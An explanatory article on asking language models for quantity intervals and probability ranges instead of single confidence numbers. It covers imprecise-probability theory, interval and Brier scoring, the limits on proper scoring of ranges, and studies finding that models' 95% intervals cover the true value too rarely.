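# Asking language models for ranges and intervals instead of single confidence numbers

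## What is a model being asked for when it is asked for a range?

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly computing how probable each possible next piece of text is and picking one. People use these models to answer factual questions and make forecasts. The answers are often wrong, so users want to know how far to trust each one, and the easiest way to find out is to ask the model. In most studies, researchers ask for a single number, such as "80% confident", but in some recent ones they ask for a lower and an upper number.

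Suppose a researcher wants a model to estimate the straight-line distance from Paris to Lyon (about 390 km). The researcher can ask in three ways. One is to ask for a *point confidence*, which consists of one guess and one probability. Kim and Kang (2026) do this in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, with the probability on a scale from 0 to 1, and a model might reply "400 km, 0.6". Another is to ask for a *quantity interval*, which consists of two distances that should enclose the true one with a chance fixed in advance, called the *nominal level*. A model might reply "between 300 and 500 km, 90% sure". *QuantSightBench* (2026) collects 90% intervals for numerical forecasts, and *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) collects 95% intervals from eleven models for population statistics such as the prevalence of health conditions. The third is to ask for a *probability range*, which consists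 of a lower and an upper probability that a claim is true. For the claim that Lyon is more than 400 km from Paris, a model might reply "between 0.4 and 0.7".

An interval and a probability range are different objects, although they look alike. Somebody who gives 300 to 500 km at 90% may have a single probability distribution in mind. For example, a bell curve centred on 400 km with a standard deviation of about 61 km puts 90% of its weight between those bounds. It gives one probability for any claim about the distance, such as 0.5 for "more than 400 km" and about 0.2 for "more than 450 km". The width of the interval comes entirely from uncertainty about the distance. A probability range of "between 0.4 and 0.7" for "more than 400 km" requires a collection of distributions, because each distribution gives that claim exactly one probability. Bell curves with the same spread and centres from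 about 385 to 432 km would produce this range.

The two kinds of range are also checked differently. Once somebody measures the distance, the interval either contains it or doesn't. The claim turns out true or false, 1 or 0, and neither value lies between 0.4 and 0.7, so a single probability range can't be checked this way. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) point out in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* that the usual scoring rules for forecasts fall short here.

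Some replies contain two numbers but are not ranges in either sense. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the prompt makes the model sort its answer into one of ten classes, each 0.1 wide, such as "Likely" (0.6-0.7) and "Almost certain" (0.9-1.0). The model cannot pick a wider class when it has no basis for an answer, so its choice is effectively a single confidence number, coarsely rounded.

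### Ignorance and indifference

A range of probabilities can show how much evidence lies behind an estimate, which a single probability cannot. The standard example uses two coins. Somebody has watched one of them come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses. Nobody has tossed the other, and it may be bent either way. The natural probability of heads is 0.5 for both, but for the tossed coin the number rests on evidence, and for the untossed one it rests on having no reason to favour either side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), following the philosopher James Joyce, describes this as a difference in the *weight* of evidence behind beliefs that agree in its *balance*. The ranges differ, with [0.5, 0.5] for the tossed coin and [0, 1] for the untossed one, or perhaps [0.1, 0.9] from somebody who rules out grossly bent coins. *Imprecise probability*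 is the theory that represents uncertainty in this way, by a set or range of probabilities.

Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, apply the same point to language models, calling the two states "indifference" and "ignorance". One of their multiple-choice questions asks which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup and lists England and Wales as separate options, although they hosted it jointly. A model that knew this would have to split its probability between them, and a model that had no idea might do the same. Yang and colleagues therefore separate first-order uncertainty, which lies in the question and which no further knowledge would remove, from second-order uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. They use the width of the range to measure second-order uncertainty.

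People's choices suggest that they treat known and unknown probabilities differently. In a problem due to Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but many would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". If they assigned a single probability to each color, the first choice would imply that red is more probable than blue, and the second would imply the reverse. The choices are consistent if red has a probability of exactly 1/3, blue has a range of [0, 2/3], and people dislike unknown odds. Not everyone shows this dislike, and some experiments have found it to be rarer than textbooks suggest.

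Defenders of single probabilities reasonably reply that the two coins differ in how far the 0.5 would move on new evidence. Someone who starts by treating every degree of bias as equally likely goes from 1/2 to 2/3 after seeing a first head, but after fifty heads in a hundred tosses, one more head moves the probability only from 0.500 to 0.505. The person's conditional probabilities therefore reflect the difference, and one number per claim is enough if one also asks how it would change with new evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants this but objects that it doesn't explain why someone would prefer to bet on the tossed coin, since both bets have the same expected value.

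Even for those who accept ranges, width is an imperfect measure of how much evidence there is. If one witness says a coin favours heads and an equally reliable witness says it favours tails, there is plenty of evidence, but the range is still wide. A model's range could likewise be wide because of conflict in what it learned rather than missing information.

### Lower and upper probabilities as prices

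The most developed account of what the two bounds mean uses bets on a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. Bruno de Finetti identified a person's probability for the claim with the one price at which that person would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket. He assumed that anyone unwilling to buy at a given price would be willing to sell at it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* recounts that C. A. B. Smith questioned this assumption in 1961 and that Peter Walley later built a full theory without it. In Walley's theory, the lower probability is the highest price at which the person would buy the ticket, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which they would sell it. Someone with the range [0.4, 0.7] would buy at 40 cents or less, sell at 70 cents or more, and do neither at a price in between, such as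 55 cents.

The bounds for a claim determine the bounds for its denial. Selling the ticket for 70 cents leaves a person in the same position as paying 30 cents for a ticket on the claim being false, so the lower probability of the denial is 0.3. The lower probabilities of the claim and its denial, 0.4 and 0.3, sum to 0.7. This falls short of 1 by 0.3, which is the width of the range and can be read as a measure of how much the evidence leaves undecided. Single probabilities for a claim and its denial always sum to 1, so at any price at least one side of the bet must look acceptable. Critics complain that this leaves no room for suspending judgement.

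Economists can check whether the ranges people state are related to their choices. In *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs*, Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill infer a person's range by matching a claim to an urn with partly known contents. The urn for [0.4, 0.7] holds a hundred balls, at least forty of them red and at least thirty blue, with no information about the other thirty. If a subject is as willing to bet on the claim as on red, and as willing to bet against the claim as on blue, that urn gives the subject's range. Both comparisons are needed because a single number would mix the range with the person's attitude to unknown odds. In their basic model of choice, a cautious person with a range of 0.4 to 0.7 could treat the claim like a known chance of 0.46, while a bolder person with the same range could treat it like a known chance of 0.55. In the laboratory, the ranges inferred from bets were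 narrower when subjects had more information. In aggregate, they resembled the ranges that subjects stated directly, though the stated ranges tended to be wider where information was plentiful.

A language model has no money to lose, and asking it about prices only produces more text. Yang and colleagues use betting prices when they want a single probability, but for a range they ask for the smallest plausible probability and the largest defensible one. The betting interpretation therefore defines what such a range should mean, but a model's two numbers may not meet that definition.

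A range such as 0.4 to 0.7 is also ambiguous in a way that Levi, in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, accused Bayesians of overlooking. It may mean that a definite probability exists somewhere in the range but the measurement failed to determine it exactly, which Levi calls imprecision. Or it may mean that no such number exists, however good the measurement, which he calls indeterminacy. (The name "imprecise probability" now covers both.) Ellsberg's urn illustrates the difference, because somebody who had a single hidden probability and chose by expected value would never make the choices described above.

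### Other signals of uncertainty

Reported numbers are only one source of information about a model's uncertainty, and much of the evidence on ranges compares these numbers with other sources.

A model's point confidences are *calibrated* if they match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 0.8 confidence are correct. The corresponding measure for quantity intervals is *coverage*, the share of intervals that contain the true value. Intervals at a nominal level of 90% should have 90% coverage. The best model in *QuantSightBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 79.1%, which means its intervals were too narrow for their level, a fault that psychologists call *overprecision*. Calibration and coverage describe batches of answers, so neither can show that a single reply is at fault.

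*Token probabilities* are the numbers that the model computes for each possible next piece of text (each token) as it writes. They differ from a probability that the model prints, which *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) lists as "a separate observable channel". They also aren't a fixed standard for checking the printed probability, because they change with the preceding text. Kim and Kang took answers that five open models had already given on four sets of questions and averaged the probabilities of each answer's tokens after different preceding texts. For the same answers, the mean score was .149 after the bare question and .732 after the prompt that had asked for a guess and a probability.

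*Sampling* means giving the model the same prompt many times, with some randomness in how it picks its words, and looking at how the answers vary. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes the common version, which is to draw several answers, group those with the same meaning, and compute the entropy of the group sizes. The entropy is zero when all the answers fall into one group. If seven answers in ten are "Canberra" and three are "Sydney", it is about 0.88 bits, close to the maximum of 1 for two groups.

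*Run-to-run spread* is the variation in a model's answers to an identical prompt. If a model gives 390 km on one run and 410 km on the next, the spread is 20 km. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) likens it to the test-retest reliability of a questionnaire, and warns that it still needs to be measured when the randomness is set to zero, because rounding in the hardware and unannounced updates to the model can still change the output. *Prompt-induced spread* is how far the answer or the point confidence moves when the same question is put in different words or a different context. Measuring it is like comparing two forms of the same test. A rewording carries no evidence about Lyon, so this movement differs from the movement on new evidence that defenders of single probabilities use to tell the two coins apart.

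The spread in a model's stated confidence across prompt wordings depends on the model and on how different the wordings are. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.126 between confidences under two prompt formats, well below its stability threshold of 0.60. *Look It Up* (2025) reports correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, but it used a hundred questions and two nearly synonymous wordings with the same scale from 0 to 1. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) is consistent with both results. It found that changing the scale or single words reduced stability less than introducing verbal expressions of confidence, and that models of up to 32 billion parameters were less stable than larger ones. Correlation also doesn't capture uniform shifts in confidence, which matter for ranges.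 If every confidence dropped by 0.2 under a new wording, the correlation would be perfect, but the spread would be 0.2.

### Reported and constructed ranges

A researcher can build a range without asking the model for one, by collecting several single answers and taking the lowest and the highest. If three runs give a claim the probabilities 0.30, 0.45 and 0.62, the range is [0.30, 0.62]. Yang and colleagues test this method alongside direct requests for a range, using answers from five runs of one model in some experiments and from three different OpenAI models in another. The method also works for quantities. A researcher can ask for a distance a hundred times, drop the five lowest and five highest replies, and use the lowest and highest of the rest as the interval.

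We know where a constructed range comes from because the researcher chose what to vary. It measures the spread between runs if the researcher repeats the prompt, the spread caused by wording if they reword it, and the disagreement between models if they ask several. Its width depends in part on that choice and on the number of answers, since another run can widen the range but never narrow it. It may also be a case of what Levi called imprecision, with the scatter coming from the measurement. A *reported* range is a pair of numbers that the model gives in a single reply, without showing where they came from. The two kinds of range need not agree. A model could report [0.6, 0.8] on every run while its point confidence for the same claim varied from 0.4 to 0.9 between wordings.

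One can ask whether reported ranges are accurate, meaning that 90% intervals contain the truth nine times in ten and that probability ranges are wide where the model lacks knowledge and narrow where it doesn't. One can also ask what the ranges represent. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) distinguishes statements of uncertainty that pass on an estimate made by a separate method from those in which the model produces the estimate as it states it. A direct request for a range gets the second kind, and the model may print two numbers simply because the prompt asked for two. This could be true even if the ranges were accurate. For example, a model might have learned from its training text that forecasters usually allow about 25% either side of a guess. Its intervals for distances could then have respectable coverage even if their widths were unrelated to its confidence in any particular answer.

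## How can a reported range be right or wrong?

A quantity interval, such as one for the distance from Paris to Lyon, is a hit if it contains the true value and a miss if it doesn't. Coverage is the share of hits over many such questions. A model can raise its coverage by giving wide intervals. If it answered every question about distances on Earth with "between 0 and 21,000 km", its coverage would be 100%, but its intervals would be useless. Coverage that matches the nominal level doesn't guarantee good intervals either. If the prompt asked for 90% intervals and the model gave that same wide interval nine times in ten and "between 1 and 2 km" the tenth time, about 90% of its intervals would contain the true value.

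*Width*, the upper bound minus the lower, measures how far an interval narrows down the answer. Scoring by width alone rewards intervals that are too narrow, since "between 400 and 400 km" gets the best possible score even when it is wrong. A fair test has to penalise both width and misses, which requires deciding how much extra width counts as much as a miss.

### The interval score

The *interval score*, also known as the Winkler score, takes this rate from the nominal level. Let α be the share of misses that the level allows, so that α is 0.1 at 90%. For an interval from L to U,

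score = (U − L) + (2/α) × (distance by which the interval misses the truth).

The distance is zero if the interval contains the truth, and lower scores are better. Suppose the truth is 70 and the level is 90%, so each unit of distance adds 2/0.1 = 20 to the score. The interval [40, 60] has a width of 20 and misses by 10, so it scores 20 + 20 × 10 = 220. The interval [30, 75] contains the truth, so it scores only its width, 45. The interval [0, 300] also contains the truth but scores 300, which is worse than the score for [40, 60].

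Because of the factor 2/α, forecasters minimize their expected score by reporting the range they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster at the 90% level raises the lower bound by 1 km. The narrower width lowers the score by 1, but if the truth lies below the bound, the miss grows by 1 km and adds 20. If the forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance of that, the expected addition is 20 × 0.05 = 1, which cancels the reduction. Raising the bound improves the expected score if the chance is smaller than 5%, and lowering it does if the chance is larger. The best lower bound is therefore the 5th percentile, or *quantile*, of the forecaster's distribution, which is the distance that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below. By the same argument, the best upper bound is the 95th percentile, which the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding. At other levels, the best bounds leave a chance of α/2 on each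 side.

For the bell curve centred on 400 km with a standard deviation of 61 km, the honest 90% interval runs from 300 to 500 km and has an expected score of about 252, where lower is better. Narrowing it to 350–450 km raises the expected score to about 383, and widening it to 200–600 km raises it to about 400. But the true answer is 390 km, so on this question the narrow interval would score 100 and the honest one 200. Honest quantiles give the best score only on average, so the score has to be averaged over many questions.

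The interval score also mixes knowledge with calibration. A forecaster with a standard deviation of 10 km who reports honest quantiles expects a score of about 41, while an equally honest one with a standard deviation of 61 km can expect no lower than 252. A poor score may therefore come from ignorance or from badly placed bounds, and you also need the coverage to tell which.

Scores are not comparable across units or confidence levels. In a plain average, a question about populations in the millions would outweigh one about distances. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by asking for powers of ten. Covering Pennsylvania would take about 10^13 pennies, so the answer is 13, and an interval from 12 to 14 has a width of 2. But the paper's scores still depend heavily on the confidence level. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, scored about 28 at the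 90% level and 238 at the 99% level. Its intervals contained the truth about equally often at both levels, but the penalty per unit of miss rose from 20 to 200.

### A claim has no value between the bounds

The interval score, where lower scores are better, fails for probability ranges. Count a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, and suppose a model gives the range [0.6, 0.8]. At the 90% level, this range scores 0.2 + 20 × 0.2 = 4.2 if the claim is true and 0.2 + 20 × 0.6 = 12.2 if it is false. The range [0, 1] scores 1 in both cases. For any claim with a probability between 5% and 95%, the 5th percentile of the outcome is 0 and the 95th is 1, so the best possible report is [0, 1], even though it gives no information about how likely the claim is.

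One could instead ask for an interval around the probability itself, but nobody observes the probability, so the interval can't be checked against it. Abdellaoui and colleagues add that interval scores usually assume the forecaster has a precise distribution over the unknown quantity. Here that would be a precise distribution over probabilities, which seems inappropriate when the aim is to learn about imprecise beliefs.

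Ranges can be checked in groups, however. If a model gives the range [0.6, 0.8] for each of a hundred claims, between 60 and 80 of them should be true. If only 30 are, many of the ranges were too high. The count can fall somewhat outside these limits by chance. If every claim had a probability of exactly 0.6 and the claims were independent, fewer than 55 would be true about one time in eight.

Passing the test doesn't show that any single range was right. If fifty of the claims were certain and the other fifty had a probability of 0.4, about 70 would be true, although no claim had a probability between 0.6 and 0.8. A worse flaw is that [0, 1] always passes, because the number of true claims out of a hundred always lies between 0 and 100. Penalizing wide ranges, as the interval score does, doesn't work, however heavily width is weighted.

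### Why no simple score rewards an honest range

The usual measure for single probabilities is the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false). Lower is better. Someone who believes a claim has a probability of 0.7 expects a score of 0.21 if they report 0.7 and 0.25 if they report 0.9. The Brier score is *strictly proper*, which means that an honest report has a better expected score than any other report.

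Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no scoring rule for probability ranges is real-valued, continuous and strictly proper (as Abdellaoui and colleagues state the result). A real-valued rule assigns a single number to each combination of report and outcome. If the rule is also continuous, a small change in the report changes that number only slightly.

It is difficult to score a range in a way that rewards honest reporting. Suppose we score exact probabilities with the Brier score, where lower is better, and need to choose a score for the range [0.4, 0.7]. A report of 0.5 scores 0.25 whether the claim is true or false. If we give the range 0.20 in both cases, someone whose probability is exactly 0.5 does better by reporting the range instead. If we give it 0.30 in both cases, everyone does better by reporting 0.5, including people whose honest answer is the range.

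Suppose a scoring rule is continuous and everyone with an exact probability strictly prefers to report it. Then for any range, some exact probability scores at least as well whether the claim is true or false, and strictly better in one of the two cases. A person who holds the range therefore has no reason to report it, even if the rule scores the range differently for true and false claims.

Singh and colleagues prove a related result under a stricter definition of honesty. They require the honest report's expected score to be at least as good as any other report's under every probability in the person's range. Someone with the range [0.4, 0.7] would need a single report that is best both if the probability is 0.4 and if it is 0.7. Only rules that give every report the same score meet this requirement, and such rules give people no incentive to report honestly.

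### Scoring a range by the decisions it supports

Some researchers reply that the theorem sets too high a standard for a score that doesn't take into account how people will use the forecast. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, argue that one can evaluate a range only relative to a decision and a model of how the data arise. They assume that the user chooses the action with the least bad worst case over the range, and they score the range by the user's resulting loss.

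Their standard example is whether to carry an umbrella. Suppose carrying it means a loss of 1 and getting wet means a loss of 4. If the forecast for rain is [0.2, 0.3], the worst-case expected loss without the umbrella is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so the user carries it and the forecast scores 1. If the forecast is [0.2, 0.24], the worst case is 0.96, so the user leaves it at home and the forecast scores 4 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. This is a sensible way to judge a forecast that somebody will act on, but it doesn't identify the honest range, because a forecast of [0.2, 0.9] also leads the user to carry the umbrella and gets the same score as [0.2, 0.3]. Singh and colleagues note that honesty is never a disadvantage under this rule, but isn't always an advantage.

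Fröhlich and Williamson also consider ranges that describe variation in the probability rather than the forecaster's ignorance. In the data model that guides their work, the probability changes from case to case, like the bias of a coin that somebody keeps swapping. They judge long-run performance by the worst case over the whole set of probabilities. Under these assumptions, the best-scoring forecast need not be calibrated, although the goals of scoring well and being calibrated agree for single probabilities. They also find that a forecaster who does not know the user's losses in advance may need to give a range.

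Singh and colleagues obtain a strictly proper rule by changing the arrangement. The decision-maker turns the reported range into one probability by taking a weighted average of its two ends, acts on that probability, and gives the forecaster a share of the proceeds. A forecaster who knows the weights beforehand can misreport the range without losing anything. With equal weights, for instance, [0.4, 0.7] and [0.5, 0.6] both become 0.55 and earn the same. The decision-maker therefore draws the weights at random after receiving the report, and the forecaster knows only how likely each draw is. Singh and colleagues prove that this rule is strictly proper if every weighting can occur and the decision-maker has a unique best action for every probability.

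For example, suppose the payment follows the Brier score and the forecaster's range is [0.4, 0.7]. The forecaster needs a single probability to calculate what a report will earn, and in this scheme gets it by using the same weights as the decision-maker. If the draw puts all the weight on the lower end, the forecaster expects to lose the square of the difference between the reported lower bound and 0.4, plus an amount that no report can avoid. If the draw puts all the weight on the upper end, the avoidable loss is the square of the difference between the reported upper bound and 0.7. Only the honest range makes the avoidable loss zero for every draw.

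The guarantee depends on the forecaster adopting the drawn weights as their own, which is a strong assumption. A forecaster might instead average over all the draws and compare how each report scores if the claim is true and if it is false. When all weights are equally likely, a report of 0.55 has an average Brier score of 0.2025 if the claim is true and 0.3025 if it is false. The honest range scores 0.21 and 0.31, which is worse in both cases. The 2012 theorem still applies to anyone who reasons this way. Singh and colleagues leave the use of their rule in machine learning to future work.

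Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, keep the ordinary scores for single forecasts but ask which forecasts a person finds admissible, meaning best under at least one of the probabilities the person holds. With any strictly proper score, somebody with the range [0.4, 0.7] will find exactly the forecasts from 0.4 to 0.7 admissible, so the list reproduces the range. But the method depends on how the person decides. Somebody who guards against the worst case will settle on one forecast, which under the Brier score is 0.5 if the range contains it and otherwise the end closest to 0.5. The ranges [0.4, 0.7] and [0.1, 0.9] would then both produce the forecast 0.5. The score also applies to one forecast at a time, so it doesn't by itself reward anyone for giving the full list.

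*Evaluating imprecise forecasts* (Konek, 2023) proposes penalties that average two types of error. Roughly, a person can endorse bets that are not worth taking or fail to endorse bets that are. Someone who reports the range [0, 1] endorses almost no bets, so they avoid the first error but make the second as fully as possible. This is a principled reason to penalize that range.

### Paying people for their ranges

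Schervish and colleagues point out a problem with asking people for the prices at which they would buy and sell a bet. Someone who must quote prices to a better-informed opponent can avoid any loss by offering to buy at 0 and sell at 1, which gives the range [0, 1] whatever the person believes.

Abdellaoui and colleagues instead match each claim to an urn with partly known contents, so that a person's attitude to unknown odds doesn't affect the result. Suppose somebody values bets at a weighted average of the lower and upper probabilities. The same weight applies to the urn and the claim, so it cancels out. The method therefore assumes that people feel the same about unknown odds in both. Urns with fully known contents would leave the range undetermined, even with separate bets on the claim and its denial. If the person treats the claim like a known chance of 0.66 and its denial like a known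 chance of 0.26, their range could be [0.5, 0.9] with a weight of 0.6 on the lower probability, or [0.65, 0.75] with a weight of 0.9.

In the experiments, each subject chose between bets on the claim and bets on various urns for up to twelve rounds, and a computer used these choices to narrow down which urn matched the claim. The subject then confirmed or corrected the result on a slider with two cursors, one for the minimum number of red balls and one for the minimum number of blue. Finally, the computer picked one of the choices at random, and the subject played that bet for €20 or nothing, on top of a fixed €10. For each choice considered separately, reporting an honest range guarantees that the subject gets the bet they prefer.

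Subjects can game the method, because the range they report also influences which choices the computer can pick. A calculating subject would therefore report [0, 0], [0, 1] or [1, 1], but only one of the 233 subjects did so for more than half of the claims. The 2012 theorem doesn't rule the method out, because the payment depends on urns of partly unknown composition as well as on the report and the outcome.

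One experiment used bags of a hundred green and yellow chips. Subjects learned the results of 4, 20 or 100 earlier draws from a bag, with each chip put back after drawing, and the method elicited their range for the next chip being green. For comparison, other subjects stated a range for the same bag directly, on a slider. These were the median widths:

| Earlier draws | Share green | Width from choices | Width stated directly |
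|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 25% | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 50% | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.50 |

With the choice method, 51 subjects saw both a bag with 4 draws and a bag with 100 draws where half the draws were green, and 49 of them had a wider range after 4 draws than after 100. For 80% of the bags, the range also contained the probability obtained by treating every composition as equally likely at first and then updating on the draws. The ranges that subjects stated directly changed much less with the number of draws. Subjects with wider ranges under one method tended to have wider ranges under the other, but the correlation was only 0.23. Researchers use direct requests with language models, though such requests work only moderately well on people.

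The other two experiments used claims from everyday life. Business students had wider ranges for marks in an essay-summary exam, which students consider unpredictable, than for marks in a mathematics exam. Subjects in Paris had somewhat wider ranges for winter temperatures in Sydney than for those in Paris, but the difference could have been due to chance.

### Sorting right answers from wrong ones

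These experiments tested whether the width of a range changes with the amount of information available. None of them could compare a range with a "true" range. It is often hard to say how much information a language model has about a question, so as a substitute, researchers check whether the model gives wider ranges to its wrong answers than to its right ones.

The usual measure of how well width separates wrong answers from right ones is *AUROC*, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Among all pairs of one wrong answer and one right answer, it is the share in which the wrong answer has the wider range, with ties counting as half. For example, a model might answer five questions and give, for each answer, a range for the probability that the answer is right. Its three right answers have ranges with widths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and its two wrong answers have widths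 of 0.3 and 0.5. The wrong answer has the wider range in every pair except the one with widths of 0.3 and 0.4, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means that the wrong answer has the wider range in every pair, and random widths would give 0.5 on average.

The name comes from another way to calculate the same number. One picks a threshold, flags every answer whose range is wider, and records the share of wrong answers and the share of right answers flagged. Plotting these two shares against each other for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it equals the share of pairs.

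A good AUROC doesn't show that the bounds are in the right place, because it depends only on the order of the widths. Suppose the narrowest range in the example was [0.85, 0.95]. If the model had reported [0.05, 0.15] instead, it would have given a right answer a very low probability, but the width and the AUROC would be the same. Dividing all the widths by ten would also leave the AUROC unchanged, although the ranges would then express near-certainty about every probability.

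A model's ranges can be correct and still have a poor AUROC. If a model has to guess how a fair coin landed, the correct range for its answer is [0.5, 0.5], and if it has to guess the roll of a fair twenty-sided die, the correct range is [0.05, 0.05]. Both ranges have zero width, but the model will be wrong half the time about the coin and nearly always about the die. Questions like these lower the AUROC because width is meant to show how little the model knows about the probability, not how likely the answer is to be wrong. A single confidence number would do better on them, since it would be low for the die. To find out whether ranges add anything, a researcher therefore has to compare their AUROC with that of the model's point confidences for the same answers.

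## How often do models' 95% intervals contain the true value?

At first, researchers trained language models to give intervals, as Andy Zou and colleagues did in 2022 with IntervalQA, a set of numerical questions they published. Later models followed instructions well enough that researchers could simply ask. In *Had Enough of Experts?* (2025), David Selby and colleagues asked models for a *prior*, the probability distribution a statistician assumes for an unknown quantity before looking at the data. They compared the models' priors with those of human experts in psychology studies and with weather records for particular cities.

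Measuring coverage requires many questions with known answers that the models are unlikely to have memorised. Two research groups have built such question sets by calculating new statistics from large existing datasets.

### Four hundred questions about populations

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, researchers at the University of Zagreb took a hundred questions from each of four sources: a survey of personality traits in different countries, the American health survey NHANES, the NCD-RisC collection of national health statistics, and job data from the recruitment site Glassdoor. One question was what percentage of people from Germany are extremely high in conscientiousness. The model had to reply with an estimate, a lower bound and an upper bound. The researchers calculated the true values from the raw data and chose statistics that aren't published in that form, so a model would have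 to work them out from related knowledge.

Only 9 to 44% of the 95% intervals contained the true value, depending on the model and its reasoning effort (a setting for how much text the model generates before it answers). Larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The figure was 20.0% for GPT-5.2 and 14.8% for smaller models in the same family. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat, which don't reason before answering, were about as overconfident as the others, so reasoning probably doesn't cause the overconfidence.

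Many of the estimates at the centre of these intervals were poor. Half of Opus 4.5's estimates were off by more than about 23% of the true value, and half of Haiku 4.5's by more than about 90%. On the American health questions, the models' median estimate for a percentage was 18.0%, but the median true value was 40.3%. The models seem to guess low when they don't know how common a condition is. This works for rare conditions. The models beat a constant guess of 50% on 97.5% of questions about those, but on only 57.8% of questions about conditions that affect more than half of people.

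A model whose estimates are often off by a quarter should give intervals wide enough to allow for that. If errors follow a bell curve, a 95% interval has to extend about 2.9 times the median error on each side, so Opus 4.5 would have needed intervals extending roughly 67% either way. The Zagreb researchers brought coverage close to 95% in most cases by conformal adjustment, which widens intervals according to past misses.

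The coverage figures leave out replies that didn't contain three usable numbers. Most of these were refusals to estimate or requests for clarification, which is reasonable behaviour from a model that doesn't know the answer. But it makes the models harder to compare, because each model's results cover a different set of questions:

| Model | No usable answer, low effort | No usable answer, high effort | Median error, low effort | Median error, high effort |
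|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 23.6% | 22.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.0% | 24.8% | 89.9% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.8% | 13.2% | 70.6% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.5% | 0% | 15.9% | 20.9% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 88.8% | 0% | 5.9% | 24.2% |

At low effort, DeepSeek-Reasoner was limited to 2,000 reasoning tokens and usually ran out before it had written an answer. It answered only about 45 of the 400 questions, and these must have been easy ones, since its median error was four times as large when it answered all 400. This makes it look like the most accurate model in the study at low effort. Gemini 3 Pro shows a milder version of the same effect.

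Unanswered questions can't explain the low coverage. Haiku 4.5 gave no usable answer to a quarter of the questions. If we count these as misses, its coverage falls from 9.5% to about 7%. If we treat them as intervals wide enough to contain any value, its coverage rises to about 32%, still far below 95%.

### Asking for a whole distribution

In *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) also used data from NHANES and Glassdoor, and added PitchBook, a database of company finance. Some of their 178 statistics are simple, such as the mean weight of American adults, but most describe a subgroup defined by one to three randomly chosen conditions, such as the mean weight of adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above some threshold. Probably nobody has published that number, but someone who knows the field could make a sensible estimate.

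Renda and colleagues asked the model for a prior distribution instead of two bounds. The model chose a bell curve, a lognormal (a skewed curve for positive quantities) or a beta distribution (for proportions), and then specified it. They tried three ways of asking for this: the distribution's parameters, five quantiles from the 5th to the 95th percentile, or a best guess and a standard deviation. They compared these on GPT-4o and o4-mini, a small reasoning model, and found no consequential difference in accuracy or calibration.

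Renda and colleagues judged the accuracy of models' priors by comparing them with estimates from small samples. For each statistic, they drew five random records from the relevant subgroup, such as five patients or five job advertisements, and used them to estimate the answer. These estimates are imprecise. If people's weights in a subgroup have a standard deviation of 20 kg, the average of five people will typically be off by about 7 kg. Most models had average errors no smaller than the five-record baseline, and some had much larger ones. Renda and colleagues conclude that a model's prior is about as accurate as an estimate from five samples.

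That figure varies widely by subject. On health statistics, o4-mini came closer to the truth than an estimate from five records 74% of the time. It beat ten records more often than not, but lost to twenty slightly more often than it won. On job data, it beat five records only 37% of the time. On company finance, it won about half the time whether the baseline had five records or thirty, perhaps because a few enormous companies can distort the average of a small sample. The priors were still useful as a starting point. When Renda and colleagues combined o4-mini's prior with the sampled records, the result beat an estimate from the records and an uninformative prior in 50% to 82% of cases.

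One of the paper's measures of stated uncertainty is the *continuous ranked probability score*, which is in effect a weighted sum of interval scores over all nominal levels, so lower is better. Dividing o4-mini's score by that of the five-record baseline gives ratios of 1.01 on company finance, 1.17 on health and 2.42 on jobs, so it did not beat the baseline on any of them. GPT-4o did worse than o4-mini on all three, with ratios of 1.10, 1.86 and 3.31.

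This score mixes accuracy with calibration, so Renda and colleagues also measured how many of the model's stated standard deviations separated each true value from the centre of its distribution. For a bell curve, 95% of true values should lie within two standard deviations. With the best models, more than 80% did so on the job and health statistics, but on company finance the range had to be widened to three standard deviations to reach 80%. These are the study's closest figures to 95% coverage, and they are much higher than the 9 to 44% from Zagreb, even though Renda's models are older and the studies share two data sources. Some of the gap may come from looking only at the best models, and the statistics differ too.

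The models were overconfident about health and company finance but, if anything, underconfident about jobs. They also tended to overestimate, since the true value fell in the lowest quarter of their distributions more than 25% of the time. For company finance, it also fell too often in the highest quarter, which happens when distributions are too narrow.

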